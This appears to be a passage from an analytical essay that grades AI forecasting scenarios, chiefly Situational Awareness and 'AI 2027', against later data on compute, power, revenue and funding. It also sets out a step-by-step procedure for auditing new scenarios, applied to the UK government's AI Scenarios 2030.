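The auditor extended Aschenbrenner's figures along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, read off the values for 2025 and looked for public figures to compare them with.

| Quantity | Forecast for 2025 | Evidence in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training cluster | 300,000 H100e, 0.3 GW | 100,000–150,000 chips, about 0.15 GW |
| World AI investment | $300 billion | about $320 billion planned by four companies |
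| AI chips shipped | 15–20 million | 12–16 million |
| AI's share of US electricity | 3% | 2.3–2.9% |
| Leading AI revenue run rate | $10 billion early in the year | Microsoft $13 billion in January, OpenAI $10 billion in June |

Investment was the best match. The $320 billion includes some non-AI spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft but leaves out other buyers, such as xAI and ByteDance. Chips were further off than the auditor thought. The two ranges overlap only between 15 and 16 million, and Epoch AI later estimated that the industry added about 13 million H100e that year.

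Aschenbrenner's clearest miss was the size of the largest cluster, which the auditor estimated was 0.2 to 0.5 orders of magnitude (1.5x to 3x) behind his forecast. Clusters of 100,000 to 150,000 chips are 2x to 3x behind, so the 1.5x figure probably counts xAI's planned expansion to 200,000. At Aschenbrenner's growth rate, a 2x to 3x gap is a delay of 7 to 12 months. The first 1 GW sites were running by late 2026, as he had forecast. But the auditor was counting chips that work together on one training run, and a site can host several runs, so the gap may not have closed completely.

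The electricity figure is the weakest in the audit because most of the capacity it counts was not yet in use. The auditor added 7–9 GW of capacity under contract or construction to the existing load and divided the total, 11–14 GW, by average US output of 480 GW. The additions included Meta's purchase of the output of an existing 1.1 GW nuclear plant, Meta's open request for up to 4 GW more, and Amazon's programme for small reactors. None of these is evidence that a data centre was drawing power in 2025. Without the additions, the load is 4–5 GW, or about 1% of US output. The forecast was still probably nearly right, because the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 need about 30 GW worldwide and 3% of US output is only 14 GW.

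The auditor also tested the three things Aschenbrenner expected to drive progress: more computation, better algorithms and "unhobbling", his term for techniques such as step-by-step reasoning that get more out of a trained model. Aschenbrenner expected each to add about half an order of magnitude a year.

The results for computation were scattered. xAI's Grok 3 was about 0.4 orders of magnitude above the trend, and recent OpenAI and Anthropic models were 0.2 to 0.5 below it. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training, was 0.76 below. The auditor then raised Behemoth's estimate two- to sixfold, arguing that the standard formula leaves out overhead. This put the model between 0.47 below the trend and level with it. The auditor made no such adjustment to GPT-4, the starting point of the trend.

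For algorithms, the auditor multiplied published savings from better optimisers (the rules that adjust a model's parameters), from models that use only part of their network for each token, and from better data, and got 3.6x on cautious figures and nearly 11x on optimistic ones. Spread over "15 months since GPT-4", these gains come to 0.4–0.8 orders of magnitude a year, which fits the forecast of about 0.5 (3.2x). But GPT-4 came out 27 months before the audit, which lowers the range to 0.25–0.46 a year, so even the optimistic figure falls short of the forecast. A commenter also pointed out that big training runs rarely use the optimisers that promise large savings. Here too the forecast looks better than the check, since 3.2x a year is within researchers' estimates of 1.5x to 10x.

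For unhobbling, the auditor estimated a gain of 0.2–0.9 orders of magnitude a year and called the method unrigorous. Forecasts of 0.3 or 0.8 would both have passed. The auditor's range for algorithms was 0.2–0.8. With ranges this wide, the audit could hardly fail a forecast. Over four years, the low ends of the two ranges combine to a 40-fold gain, and the high ends to a gain of about 6 million-fold.

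Two people commented on a draft, but nobody else graded the evidence. Another person grading it would probably have noticed the 15 months. The audit is good evidence on investment and the cluster, but weak evidence on algorithms and unhobbling.

### "AI 2027" and the 65% figure

The AI Futures Project instead estimated a pace for each of 15 numerical predictions, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The table gives the results the project has discussed most.

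| Measure | In the story | In reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | about 0.2 |
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | two versions | measured by METR | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Leading company's run rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion | about 1.16 |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October | 0.44 |
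| Speed-up of AI research from AI help | not comparable | uncertain | 0.17 |

Two of these paces are calculated from other figures. The SWE-bench pace comes from a score that started at 72% and rose 2.5 percentage points instead of the predicted 13. The revenue pace comes from the 80% average for revenue and valuation that the newsletter Second Thoughts quoted from the project's grading.

The task-length measure has two scores because the project published a graph with an error. Progress in the METR data is slightly ahead of the path the project's model produced, but a third slower than the path on the graph.

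The 0.17 for research speed also depends on the starting point. When they wrote the scenario, its authors overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research. After METR ran a controlled trial in which experienced programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them, the project lowered its estimate for early 2025. Its estimate for the end of the year came out close to its original estimate for the start, so there was almost no progress measured from the original starting point. Kokotajlo told Second Thoughts that the slope was similar to what he had expected but the whole line was lower. He is probably right that 0.17 understates the rate of progress, but the lower level still matters because, in the scenario, research takes off only after AI reaches a high absolute level of research ability.

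Compute was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. The project's best guess is that no company had run one substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, from February 2025, but it is very unsure because companies rarely publish their training compute.

### Four averages and four dates

The 65% is an average over categories of prediction, and the versions of this average that the project displays range from 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The difference comes largely from compute, which accounts for seven of the 15 predictions and so has more weight when each prediction counts equally. If those seven averaged 100%, the other eight would have averaged 53%.

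The project prefers the category average because it thinks the main uncertainty is how much AI capability a given amount of compute will produce. That makes sense for forecasting superintelligence, but the compute predictions alone are more useful for checking whether the chips and power are arriving. The scenario did well on those predictions.

The choice matters because the project uses the pace to move the story's dates. It divides the time from the scenario's release in April 2025 to each later event by the pace. The table does this for two events in the story: AI taking over coding at the start of 2027 and superintelligence arriving at the end of that year.

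| Average | Pace | AI takes over coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest by category | 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| Headline figure | 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| Mean of predictions | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Median of predictions | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The spread in the last column is 17 months. The project's own range was originally late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the project moved that range to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

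This method assumes that the later part of the story will be delayed by the same proportion as the early part. A reader of Second Thoughts objected that "AI 2027" is two stories, one of steady progress until early 2027 and one of a sudden leap afterwards, and that getting the first right is little evidence for the second. The newsletter had argued that people who expect an explosion and people who expect slower, messier progress make much the same predictions until very capable AI arrives. Lifland disagreed, and expects evidence for one view or the other to appear before then, though it will need careful interpretation. The 2025 grades contain little such evidence apart from the research speed-up, the measure with the worst data.

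### Authors grading themselves

The project had an interest in a good score, but it chose a headline figure below the 75% and 84% it could have used. The project could more easily have been generous in grading the story's descriptions, most of which it judged to be on pace. It admits that some of these descriptions were already true when the scenario came out.

Readers disputed other grades. One asked how the project could grade its prediction that the leading company would be 3–9 months ahead of its rivals when it now put the lead at 0–2 months and didn't name the leader. The same reader noted that companies now seem to release their best models within about a month, much sooner than the story suggested. One of the post's authors agreed and admitted they had forgotten to mention this. Another reader objected to the verdict that bioweapon capabilities "seem on track", which was based on OpenAI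 and Anthropic having adopted stricter safety levels. Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out the need for them.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and put progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace, with 75% as its working figure. The rise from 65% isn't evidence that progress sped up, because the set of predictions changed. The project dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had scored badly, and the late-2025 compute predictions, which had mostly scored well. It also split the research speed-up into separate public and internal estimates. The scenario's largest numerical error was now on public concern about AI, which hadn't risen in the survey the project had chosen. The project also judged that China's government had not consolidated the country's AI companies into one effort, which the scenario had predicted for mid-2026.

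The grade for valuation depended heavily on the date of the check. It was 0.44 at the end of 2025. A few months later, Lifland told readers of Second Thoughts that valuation was about on trend, with private trading putting Anthropic and OpenAI near the story's figure of $1 trillion for April 2026. Anthropic then went public at $1.5 trillion, well short of the $2.5 trillion in the project's February post for the end of the year.

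### Where the retrospectives disagree

OpenAI's $20 billion run rate at the end of 2025 was slightly above the "AI 2027" projection but at the bottom of Aschenbrenner's range of $20–40 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the run rate at just over $40 billion in late August, well short of the $100 billion Aschenbrenner projected for mid-2026.

Other reviewers of Situational Awareness reached different totals mainly because they graded different claims. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) covers eight predictions and rates three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The success rate is therefore three in four among predictions with a verdict, or three in eight overall. One of the three successes, the growth of effective compute, rests on the 2025 audit, so it adds no independent support. The scorecard's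 author runs a website that tracks the predictions and used Anthropic's Claude for much of the research.

The failed prediction was Aschenbrenner's claim that open-source models would fade. The reviewer judged the best open models to be only three to six months behind the leaders in mid-2026. A commenter thought they were much further behind and that the leading companies clearly had an advantage. The reviewer defended the grade but promised to change it if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two generations of models. Few of the other reviews include a rule like this, which lets readers check whether the reviewer has changed the standard afterwards.

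The scorecard leaves out most of Aschenbrenner's political forecasts. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that by May 2026 Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology and infrastructure had mostly held, while the political ones mostly had not. The leading AI companies hadn't merged into a national project, Congress hadn't approved trillions of dollars in spending, and the US had loosened its chip export controls instead of tightening them. Dubach argues that scenarios with dated events work well for quantities that follow steady trends, such as computing and power use, but badly for elections and coalitions. This seems right, though some of the political forecasts have deadlines in 2028 or later.

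AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* (2025) raised a problem that none of the scores resolves. Aschenbrenner may turn out to be right about the jump in capability by 2027 even if larger training runs disappoint, because unhobbling supplied nearly all of it. A grader who checked only the total would call that a success, but someone who had used his method to plan chip and power purchases would have bought the wrong amount.

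### How often do scenarios fail?

These checks can't give a failure rate, because the scenarios weren't chosen at random. People audited "AI 2027" and Situational Awareness because they were famous and full of numbers. "The Industrial Explosion" gives no dates, so its timing can't be checked, and most of "AI 2040" is still in the future. A vague story about AI transforming society by the 2030s will never be audited, whether it turns out to be right or wrong. According to the two-year scorecard, the same thing happens within a scenario, since the concrete claims get grades and the strategic ones often don't.

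Success also influences who gets to write the next scenario. Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, it reads like a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the following years. OpenAI hired him a year after he published it, and he later founded the AI Futures Project. Forecasters whose 2021 scenarios went badly wrong are much less likely to have had a well-known sequel for anyone to grade. His record is a reason to take his forecasts seriously, but it doesn't show how well scenarios do in general.

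The closest thing to a success rate is the record of the State of AI Report, which ends each year with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. That is 48% correct, or 57% with half credit for partly correct ones. The report grades its own predictions, and each is a single event, whereas a scenario usually needs several events to happen together. If five predictions each had a 48% chance and were independent, all five would come true less than 3% of the time. A scenario's predictions aren't independent, because fast AI progress would make many of them more likely at once, so the true chance would lie between 3% and 48%.

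### Inconsistent at publication or wrong later

A scenario can contradict itself or the known limits of supply when it is published, or it can be consistent and later turn out wrong. A single failure rate would combine these two kinds of failure.

The SWE-bench prediction in "AI 2027" was too high, although it broke no accounting rule and no supply limit ruled it out. Other forecasters made the same mistake. In a survey of predictions for 2025, covered in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, respondents expected a score of 88% by December and the actual score was 81%, according to the AI Futures Project. The respondents also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

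Dean's spending forecast for 2027 left far too little for buildings and power equipment, as a reader could have worked out in 2025. But his total of $1 trillion is close to what analysts now expect the largest cloud companies to spend.

A forecast can also get the physical inputs right and still reach a badly wrong conclusion. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on the forum LessWrong quoted a retrospective on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" forecast, which estimated when companies could afford the computing for transformative AI. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy. But she assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and they improved by 200%, an error that no check of chips or budgets would have found. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7x gain and 200% to 243x.

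### A study that would give a rate

Researchers would first need a list of scenarios compiled without regard to how they turned out. They could search forums, think-tank reports and books for every story about AI that gives dates and was published between, say, 2015 and 2025, then draw 100 at random. They would have to keep the vague ones in the sample, because the share of scenarios that nobody can score is also a useful result.

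Two people would then independently extract the claims from each scenario, without looking up what happened, and compare their lists. For the consistency test, they would use only data available when the scenario was published, since a forecaster in 2021 couldn't have known about the memory shortage of 2026. They would also record how large a correction each inconsistency needs. Otherwise Forethought's slip of writing billions for trillions would count as much as assuming a chip plant that nobody could build in time.

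The outcome test should measure how many months early or late each event was, because a hit-or-miss grade treats a one-month delay the same as a ten-year delay. Events whose predicted dates haven't arrived would count as unresolved, not as successes. The graders should set the data source and tolerance for each prediction in advance, and none of them should have written a scenario in the sample.

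A rate is also hard to interpret without a comparison. The researchers could compare each scenario with a straight-line extension of the trend on its publication date, and with surveys like the one of forecasters, in which many people gave numbers for the same questions. A scenario that does no better than the trend line may still explain events well, but its details have not made the forecast more accurate.

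If 30 of the 100 scenarios failed, the margin of error on the failure rate would be about nine percentage points either way. With 20 scenarios and the same failure rate, it would be about 20 points. Counting several hundred individual claims instead would reduce the margin less than it might seem, because claims from the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. The study could start checking scenarios for consistency now, but most of the outcome checks on scenarios from the past few years would have to wait until the early 2030s.

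## Which physical and economic objections have events overtaken?

People who objected to the scenarios were also making forecasts. A critic who says that no company will earn $140 billion in 2027, or that nobody can power a 10 GW cluster by 2028, has given a number and a date that readers can check.

### Revenue

One of the earliest detailed objections to "AI 2027" was about money. Randaly (2025) called Dean's $140 billion for 2027 implausible in *Comments on "AI 2027"*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 11 April 2025. OpenAI didn't expect to pass $125 billion a year until 2029. Randaly also criticised the work of FutureSearch, a forecasting firm that had supplied much of the reasoning behind the figure. FutureSearch estimated that OpenAI had 27 million paying subscribers in April 2025, when it had 20 million. It also seemed to assume that OpenAI would have a near-monopoly on AI agents, which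 carry out tasks for their users. Randaly thought this unlikely, because OpenAI had no significant technical lead and large companies buy software differently from consumers.

Dean replied that the $140 billion was for whichever company is in the lead and assumed AI would improve as fast as in the story. He agreed that it wasn't a good central forecast without that assumption. Randaly had already granted the assumption and still disagreed, because the story's company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals and six-figure software contracts often take longer than that to close.

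By October 2026 Anthropic was the leader, with a run rate of $81 billion against about $50 billion at OpenAI. It had also overtaken OpenAI among business customers, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). So Randaly was right to doubt the monopoly, and will probably be right about OpenAI's revenue too, because OpenAI would have to nearly triple its run rate by mid-2027 to earn $140 billion that year. But companies have bought AI much faster than Randaly expected. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

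No company has earned $140 billion yet. To reach that by mid-2027, Anthropic would need 1.7 times its October run rate, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that it has returned to an operating loss. Still, the forecast is holding up better than Dean's defence of it, which tied the revenue to the story's pace of AI progress. Revenue has roughly kept to the story's schedule, while AI progress has fallen behind it.

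### Funding

Randaly also expected the money to run out. If one leading company's research spending kept growing 2.6x a year, it would go from $4 billion in 2024 to $70 billion in 2027 and $183 billion in 2028, more than the $155 billion that venture capitalists worldwide invested in business software in 2024. Randaly argued that investors ultimately care about profit, that OpenAI wouldn't make any, and that it would never again raise as much as it just had. Randaly also thought Anthropic and xAI would probably have run out of money by the time OpenAI needed more.

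Anthropic has raised $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz, and about $105 billion more from its IPO and a private share sale held alongside it. Randaly had compared the sums with venture capital, but much of the money came from stock-market investors and suppliers such as Google and Nvidia.

The cost estimate in the post also looks too high, at least for Anthropic. Randaly thought most AI companies spend about 75% of their revenue on delivering the product, excluding research. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026, which should include research, was about 55% of its revenue. OpenAI fits the argument better, since it still spends about two dollars for every dollar it earns.

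Events have not yet settled Randaly's main prediction, that research spending would fall at least tenfold if AI hadn't transformed research by about 2028.

### Power for the large clusters

The doubts about Aschenbrenner's clusters are mostly unresolved too. *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (Nautilus, 2024), written the same month as *Situational Awareness*, accepts that AI will soon outsmart humans but argues that Aschenbrenner underestimates the need for energy and data. A 10 GW cluster in 2028 would need about ten new power plants. Building a 100 GW cluster and a robot workforce within six years would mean changing the whole world economy, because making more of an advanced product requires making more of all its components. The reviewer adds that anything people have to do is slow. CERN, the European physics laboratory, spent $20 million and several years just on a plan for its next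 collider.

The reviewer never disputed the 1 GW cluster that Aschenbrenner forecast for 2026, so its arrival doesn't count against the review. The reviewer's doubt about the 10 GW cluster, forecast for 2028, looks sound at the moment, because the largest site that Epoch AI expects by then has about 2.7 GW. The 100 GW cluster isn't due until 2030.

Events have tested some of this reasoning, however. xAI bought a warehouse in Memphis for Colossus 2 on 7 March 2025. By 22 August, SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers there, enough to cool about 200 MW of equipment, and by September 2026 the site had 946 MW of computing hardware. CERN is therefore a poor guide to how fast a rich company can equip a building it already owns.

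The objection about component shortages was partly right. Packaging capacity and the memory market both roughly doubled in 2025, but the big chip designers also took over memory that had previously gone to China. They can't do that again, so component shortages should slow them more from now on.

In September 2024 the press reported that OpenAI wanted data centres of 5 GW each. Alex de Vries, who runs the energy research company Digiconomist, told Fortune (2024) that seven of them would use twice as much power as New York State, or more than 1% of the world's electricity, which he called "an extreme amount". His arithmetic was right, since 35 GW running all year is about 307 TWh. But by the end of 2025 the industry had sold AI chips that need about 30 GW at full load, close to the total de Vries called extreme, though spread over many sites. No company has a 5 GW site yet.

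The 10 GW that "AI 2027" gives its leading company should be easier to reach than Aschenbrenner's cluster, because the company can spread it over many sites. SemiAnalysis thinks SpaceX, which now owns xAI, can pass 10 GW by the end of 2027. At $45 billion per gigawatt, the $278 billion SpaceX plans to spend that year would buy about 6 GW. To reach 10 GW, it would therefore need about 4 GW at the end of 2026, and Colossus 2 has about 1.3 GW. SemiAnalysis also assumes that each gigawatt serving customers can earn $100 billion a year. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $10 billion per gigawatt, counting the power for its research chips.

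### Data

*AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, Lawfare, August 2024), an early criticism of Situational Awareness, argues that AI developers could run out of high-quality public text around 2028 and that copyright lawsuits could take away some of the text they already use. Neither claim has been settled. The article makes no objection about power, chips or finance.

Kannegieter's claim that language models can't reason is the one in his article that events have most thoroughly overtaken. His evidence was that the best score on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, was 43% in July 2024, compared with 84% for the average person. Two years later the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. No audit of chips or power could have shown that the claim was wrong.

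### One company with the whole world's chips

Dave Friedman's objection to "AI 2027" was mistaken when he made it. He assigned the world's entire stock of 100 million H100 equivalents to one company, so he calculated that it needed 70 GW, although it needs about 10 GW.

Friedman's 70 GW figure assumes 100 million H100s, each drawing its rated 700 watts. It leaves out the power used by the rest of the server and by cooling, but newer chips should do the same work with less power by 2027. These two errors nearly cancel out, so 70 GW is a reasonable estimate for the world.

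That much power is absurd for one company, because it would be 14% of average US electricity output and 37 times the power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The actual forecast is 2% of US output and about five times OpenAI's 2025 level.

The reader who corrected Friedman in the comments arrived at too low a number. He quoted 5.4 GW for the company, and calculated 7.7 GW by assuming that all its chips are Nvidia Rubins. That calculation leaves out the company's older, less efficient hardware and uses 14 million H100e, which is 18% of 80 million. Those two numbers come from the August to December 2027 row of Dean's table of training runs, but the world's stock grows to 100 million by the end of December.

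### Objections that held

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth in training compute would slow, and so far the largest runs have grown more slowly than "AI 2027" predicted. In Dean's compute forecast for that scenario, the leading company finishes a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP by February 2026, four times as large as its previous one. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's best guess was that nobody had done a run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025.

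Epoch AI's explanation was that larger investments take longer to build, but a chip shortage probably wasn't the cause. Dean's run uses 40% of the leading company's hardware, or about 650,000 H100e. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, 40% of which is 680,000. As Dean expected, a run of that size would probably have needed several data centres working together, which is difficult. OpenAI may also have decided that its chips were more valuable for other stages of training and for serving customers. The critics were right about the result, but it is weak evidence for a physical limit.

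Doubts about OpenAI's spending plans also held up, at least in part. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to build 30 GW while earning about $13 billion a year, and called it a high-stakes financial gamble. The price of $47 billion per gigawatt was realistic, but a year's revenue was only about 1% of the commitment. Four months later, The News International's *OpenAI annualized revenue hits $25 billion milestone amid global adoption surge* gave a spending target of about $600 billion through 2030, which would buy about 13 GW at the same price. If the two figures cover the same period, OpenAI has cut its plans by more than half, but some of the $1.4 trillion could be for after 2030.

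A narrower version of the power objection has also survived. According to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, the US has enough energy, but connecting new data centres and power plants to the grid takes a long time. Texas's pause on new connections has lengthened the wait.

### Why the others failed

Several critics treated present capacity as a limit. Randaly compared the AI companies' needs with one year's venture capital. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of 30 GW for US AI data centres in 2030 was more careful, but it has since published higher figures to replace it. Works in Progress cites a forecast by Epoch AI and EPRI that AI will use 100 GW worldwide in 2030. Power use would have to grow only 27% a year to reach that from the 30 GW of chips sold by the end of 2025, and it has been doubling.

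Capacity grows when customers will pay enough for it, and AI companies pay a lot because their chips lose value every month they sit idle. An estimate based on last year's prices leaves out suppliers who would enter the market or expand at a higher price. Higher prices have been more effective at expanding the supply of chip packaging and trailer-mounted turbines than of anything that needs a permit.

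Small local batteries and solar farms, like on-site power, are a way to pay more to avoid a delay. A writer for Works in Progress told a reader that they cost more per kilowatt than large ones, but that utilities can install them sooner because they don't have to wait in the queue for large power plants. Critics who consider only how long the cheapest method takes will therefore predict too late a date.

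Using the wrong total or starting point can mislead optimists as well. In 2026 some investors believed that OpenAI's run rate had reached $70 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. OpenAI had told them that revenue had grown 70%, and they applied that growth to their own August estimate of $40 billion. The real run rate was about $50 billion, so if the 70% growth led up to that figure, it started from about $29 billion.

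### From 1 GW to 100 GW

Critics were wrong about power, chips and money in 2024 and 2025, but the table shows why they could still be right about 2030. It uses current costs and the figure of 4,200 workers per gigawatt from *Thoughts on the AI buildout*.

| | 1 GW | 10 GW | 100 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of average US electricity output | 0.2% | 2% | 21% |
| Cost | $45 billion | $450 billion | $4.5 trillion |
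| Cost compared with the 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | 6% | 62% | 6 times |
| Construction workers | 4,200 | 42,000 | 417,000 |
| Share of US electricians, if they are half the workers | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

A company can build 1 GW by using slack in the economy, such as an empty warehouse, spare turbines and electricians from nearby. The economy doesn't have enough slack for 100 GW, so turbine factories must expand and more electricians must train first. The cost in the last column is more than four times the roughly $1 trillion Aschenbrenner expected, though it falls to about $1.6 trillion if his 100 million H100e need only 35 GW.

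A forecaster who thinks nobody in the US can power a cluster larger than 5 GW and one who puts the limit at 200 GW would both have expected a 1 GW cluster in 2026, so its arrival gives no reason to prefer either view. Several objections failed because suppliers had more room to expand than the critics thought, so those failures aren't independent evidence. If suppliers run out of room to expand, objections about power, chips and workers could all start to prove right at about the same time.

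*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolated past growth to project that the largest system in 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW. The largest site now has about 1.3 GW, and if its power keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach 9 GW in early 2029. A critic who treated that projection as an upper limit would then be wrong. But the same pace gives only about 39 GW at the end of 2030, so the Nautilus reviewer would still be right about the 100 GW cluster.

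## What would a systematic check of a new scenario look like?

An auditor who works in a fixed order and records the source of each figure is less likely to use the wrong total or treat this year's supply as a limit, as several critics did.

Climate researchers already check scenarios this way. *A multidimensional feasibility evaluation of low-carbon scenarios* (Brutschin, Pianta and colleagues, 2021) uses 24 indicators, such as the rise in wind power's share of electricity over a decade, and sets levels for medium and high concern based on historical data and earlier studies. The Scenario Compass Initiative's *Types* describes a newer system, in which climate modellers compare a scenario first with past data and then with announced projects and normal growth rates. Climate scenarios come as tables of numbers, but most AI scenarios are prose, so an auditor has to extract the numbers first.

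### The procedure

1. List every dated claim, along with the sentence it comes from. Include claims without numbers, such as "most firms automate many roles".
2. Mark each quantity as stated, derived or undetermined.
3. Fill in the accounts year by year, using the stock, power, spending and share identities. Start with a year that has already ended, so that a wrong starting figure shows up at once.
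4. Compare each flow with the capacity that exists, the capacity under construction and the capacity that suppliers could still build by the date.
5. Find the first constraint that binds.
6. Put a range on every borrowed number and carry the ranges through to the result.
7. Grade the finding as no precedent, not yet ordered, undeliverable by the date or contradictory. A quantity can also pass or stay undetermined.
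8. Report the single change that would repair the story.

The second step is easy when a scenario contains even one number. In one of the five scenarios for policymakers in Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the largest models use well over 10^27 training operations by mid-2026. At Dean's rate, 10^27 operations would take about 330,000 H100s four months. A run that size on 2025 chips would need roughly 0.4 GW, which several sites could supply by the end of 2026.

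The third step has to cover every year because a story can begin and end with consistent numbers and still break a rule in between. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a program that generates scenarios, handles this with rules that must hold after every event. In its example, based on the 1973 oil crisis, an embargo requires a united cartel, so the program rejects any story in which the cartel splits while the embargo continues, even though each event is possible when it happens.

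In the fifth step, an auditor shouldn't average the constraints. Brutschin and colleagues combine their scores with a geometric mean. If low, medium and high concern score 1, 2 and 3, four low scores and one high one average 1.25, which is close to low concern. Averaging may be reasonable for comparing hundreds of climate pathways, but a chip maker without memory can't make chips, however many wafers it has.

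### A scenario with no infrastructure figures

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five stories meant for testing government policy. None gives a figure for gigawatts, chips or capital spending. For the first edition, in 2023, the office chose five uncertainties with two extremes each, which made 32 combinations. It removed the implausible and incoherent ones, and experts voted on the remaining 13. The new edition has six uncertainties, and the office describes its stories as internally coherent. Coherence here concerns whether, for example, high capability fits with low adoption, and doesn't cover quantities. An annex assumes that the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing exponentially, and recommends more modelling of technical limits.

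The publication does give figures for past trends, but three of them need correcting. The annex reports that the performance of leading chip clusters doubles every ten months and that clusters will therefore be up to 20 times more powerful by 2028. That rate gives a factor of eight from June 2026 to the end of 2028. Twenty would be right if the annex's "today" meant spring 2025, so the sentence is probably left over from an earlier draft. The annex also says training compute grows by more than 400% a year, which is fivefold, but EPRI's figure is 4.2-fold. The introduction dates AI's ability to complete four-minute software tasks to March 2024, but GPT-4, the model that could do this, came out in March 2023. None of these errors changes a scenario, but an auditor who extended the first one to 2030 would start with clusters 2.5 times too powerful.

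The most extreme scenario, "Take-Off", is the most useful one to check. In it, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. The leading US companies merge into a partnership with the government, UK growth rises and many people lose their jobs.

In "Take-Off", growth reaches "levels of the post-war boom". The British economy grew about 3% a year from 1950 to 1973, and Western Europe's grew nearly 5%. The text doesn't specify which boom it means, so the range is 3–5%. The milder "Augmented Growth" is more precise. It has "early-2000s growth rates", which were a little under 3% in the UK, and an economy that could expand by as much as a third over the 2030s, or 2.9% a year, so the two descriptions agree.

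"Take-Off" describes unemployment as "above recession levels" in one sentence and "recession-level" in another. UK unemployment peaked at about 8.5% after the 2008 crisis and about 12% in the 1980s. It is about 5% now, so a rise to 8.5–12% would put 1.3 to 2.5 million more people out of work. Only half of those replaced find new jobs, so AI must have displaced 2.5 to 5 million. This is a rough figure, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed, while school leavers who never find a job do.

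**Productivity.** The text gives no figure for output per worker, but it follows from the ranges for output and employment. If output grows 3–5% a year for two years while employment falls by 4–7% in total, output per worker has to rise by 5–9% a year.

**Chips and power.** The number of chips needed to replace 2.5 to 5 million people depends on how many workers one H100e can stand in for. Dean's million fast copies work out at about 55 people per H100e, so 50 is a reasonable upper figure, and one is a deliberately cautious lower figure. Even at one person per H100e, the $12–19 billion of yearly revenue that a gigawatt needs comes to $13,000–21,000 a year per AI worker, less than half of typical UK full-time pay. So the office's assumption that AI is much cheaper than people holds across the whole range.

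The UK's AI workers would therefore need 50,000 to 5 million H100e. At 500 to 1,100 watts each, that is anywhere from 0.025 to 5.5 GW, a 220-fold range. But it is unlikely that all three inputs are at their extremes together. If they are independent, and each range is equally likely to be too high or too low, the logarithms of the ranges combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

combined range = exp(√(ln(2)² + ln(50)² + ln(2.2)²)) ≈ 57-fold

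This gives a range of 0.05 to 2.8 GW, with a central estimate of about 0.4 GW. The range is only slightly wider than the 50-fold uncertainty about workers per H100e, so better data on unemployment or chip efficiency would barely narrow it.

| Quantity | Value implied | Source passage | Best current figure | Growth needed | Fastest precedent | Lead time | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK economic growth | 3–5% a year | "levels of the post-war boom" | a little over 1% | 2–4 times the current rate | about 3% in the UK, 1950–73; nearly 5% in Western Europe | none given | Pass |
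| UK unemployment, end of 2030 | 8.5–12% | "above recession levels" | about 5% | 3.5–7 points in 18 months | about 4 points in 18 months, 1980–81 | 6 months before the public gets a new model | Lower half passes, upper half has no precedent |
| Output per UK worker | rises 5–9% a year | derived from the two rows above | rises about 0.5% a year | at least 10 times the current rate | about 2.5% in the UK and 7.5% in Japan, 1950–73 | none given | No precedent in a leading economy |
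| AI workers run by the US partnership | 2–10 million, on 40,000 to 10 million H100e | "millions of the most intelligent AI 'remote workers'" | 1.7 million H100e at OpenAI, end of 2025 | up to 6 times | world stock tripled in 2025 | 1–3 years for a data centre | Pass |
| Power for the UK's AI workers | 0.05–2.8 GW | "only half of those replaced find new employment" | UK uses a little over 30 GW on average | up to 9% of UK use | 946 MW at one site in 18 months | 1–3 years, longer with a new grid connection | Pass |
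| Robots | undetermined | "complex tasks in dynamic real-world environments" | 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 | undetermined | output doubled every 6 months | 6–9 months for a factory in China | Undetermined |

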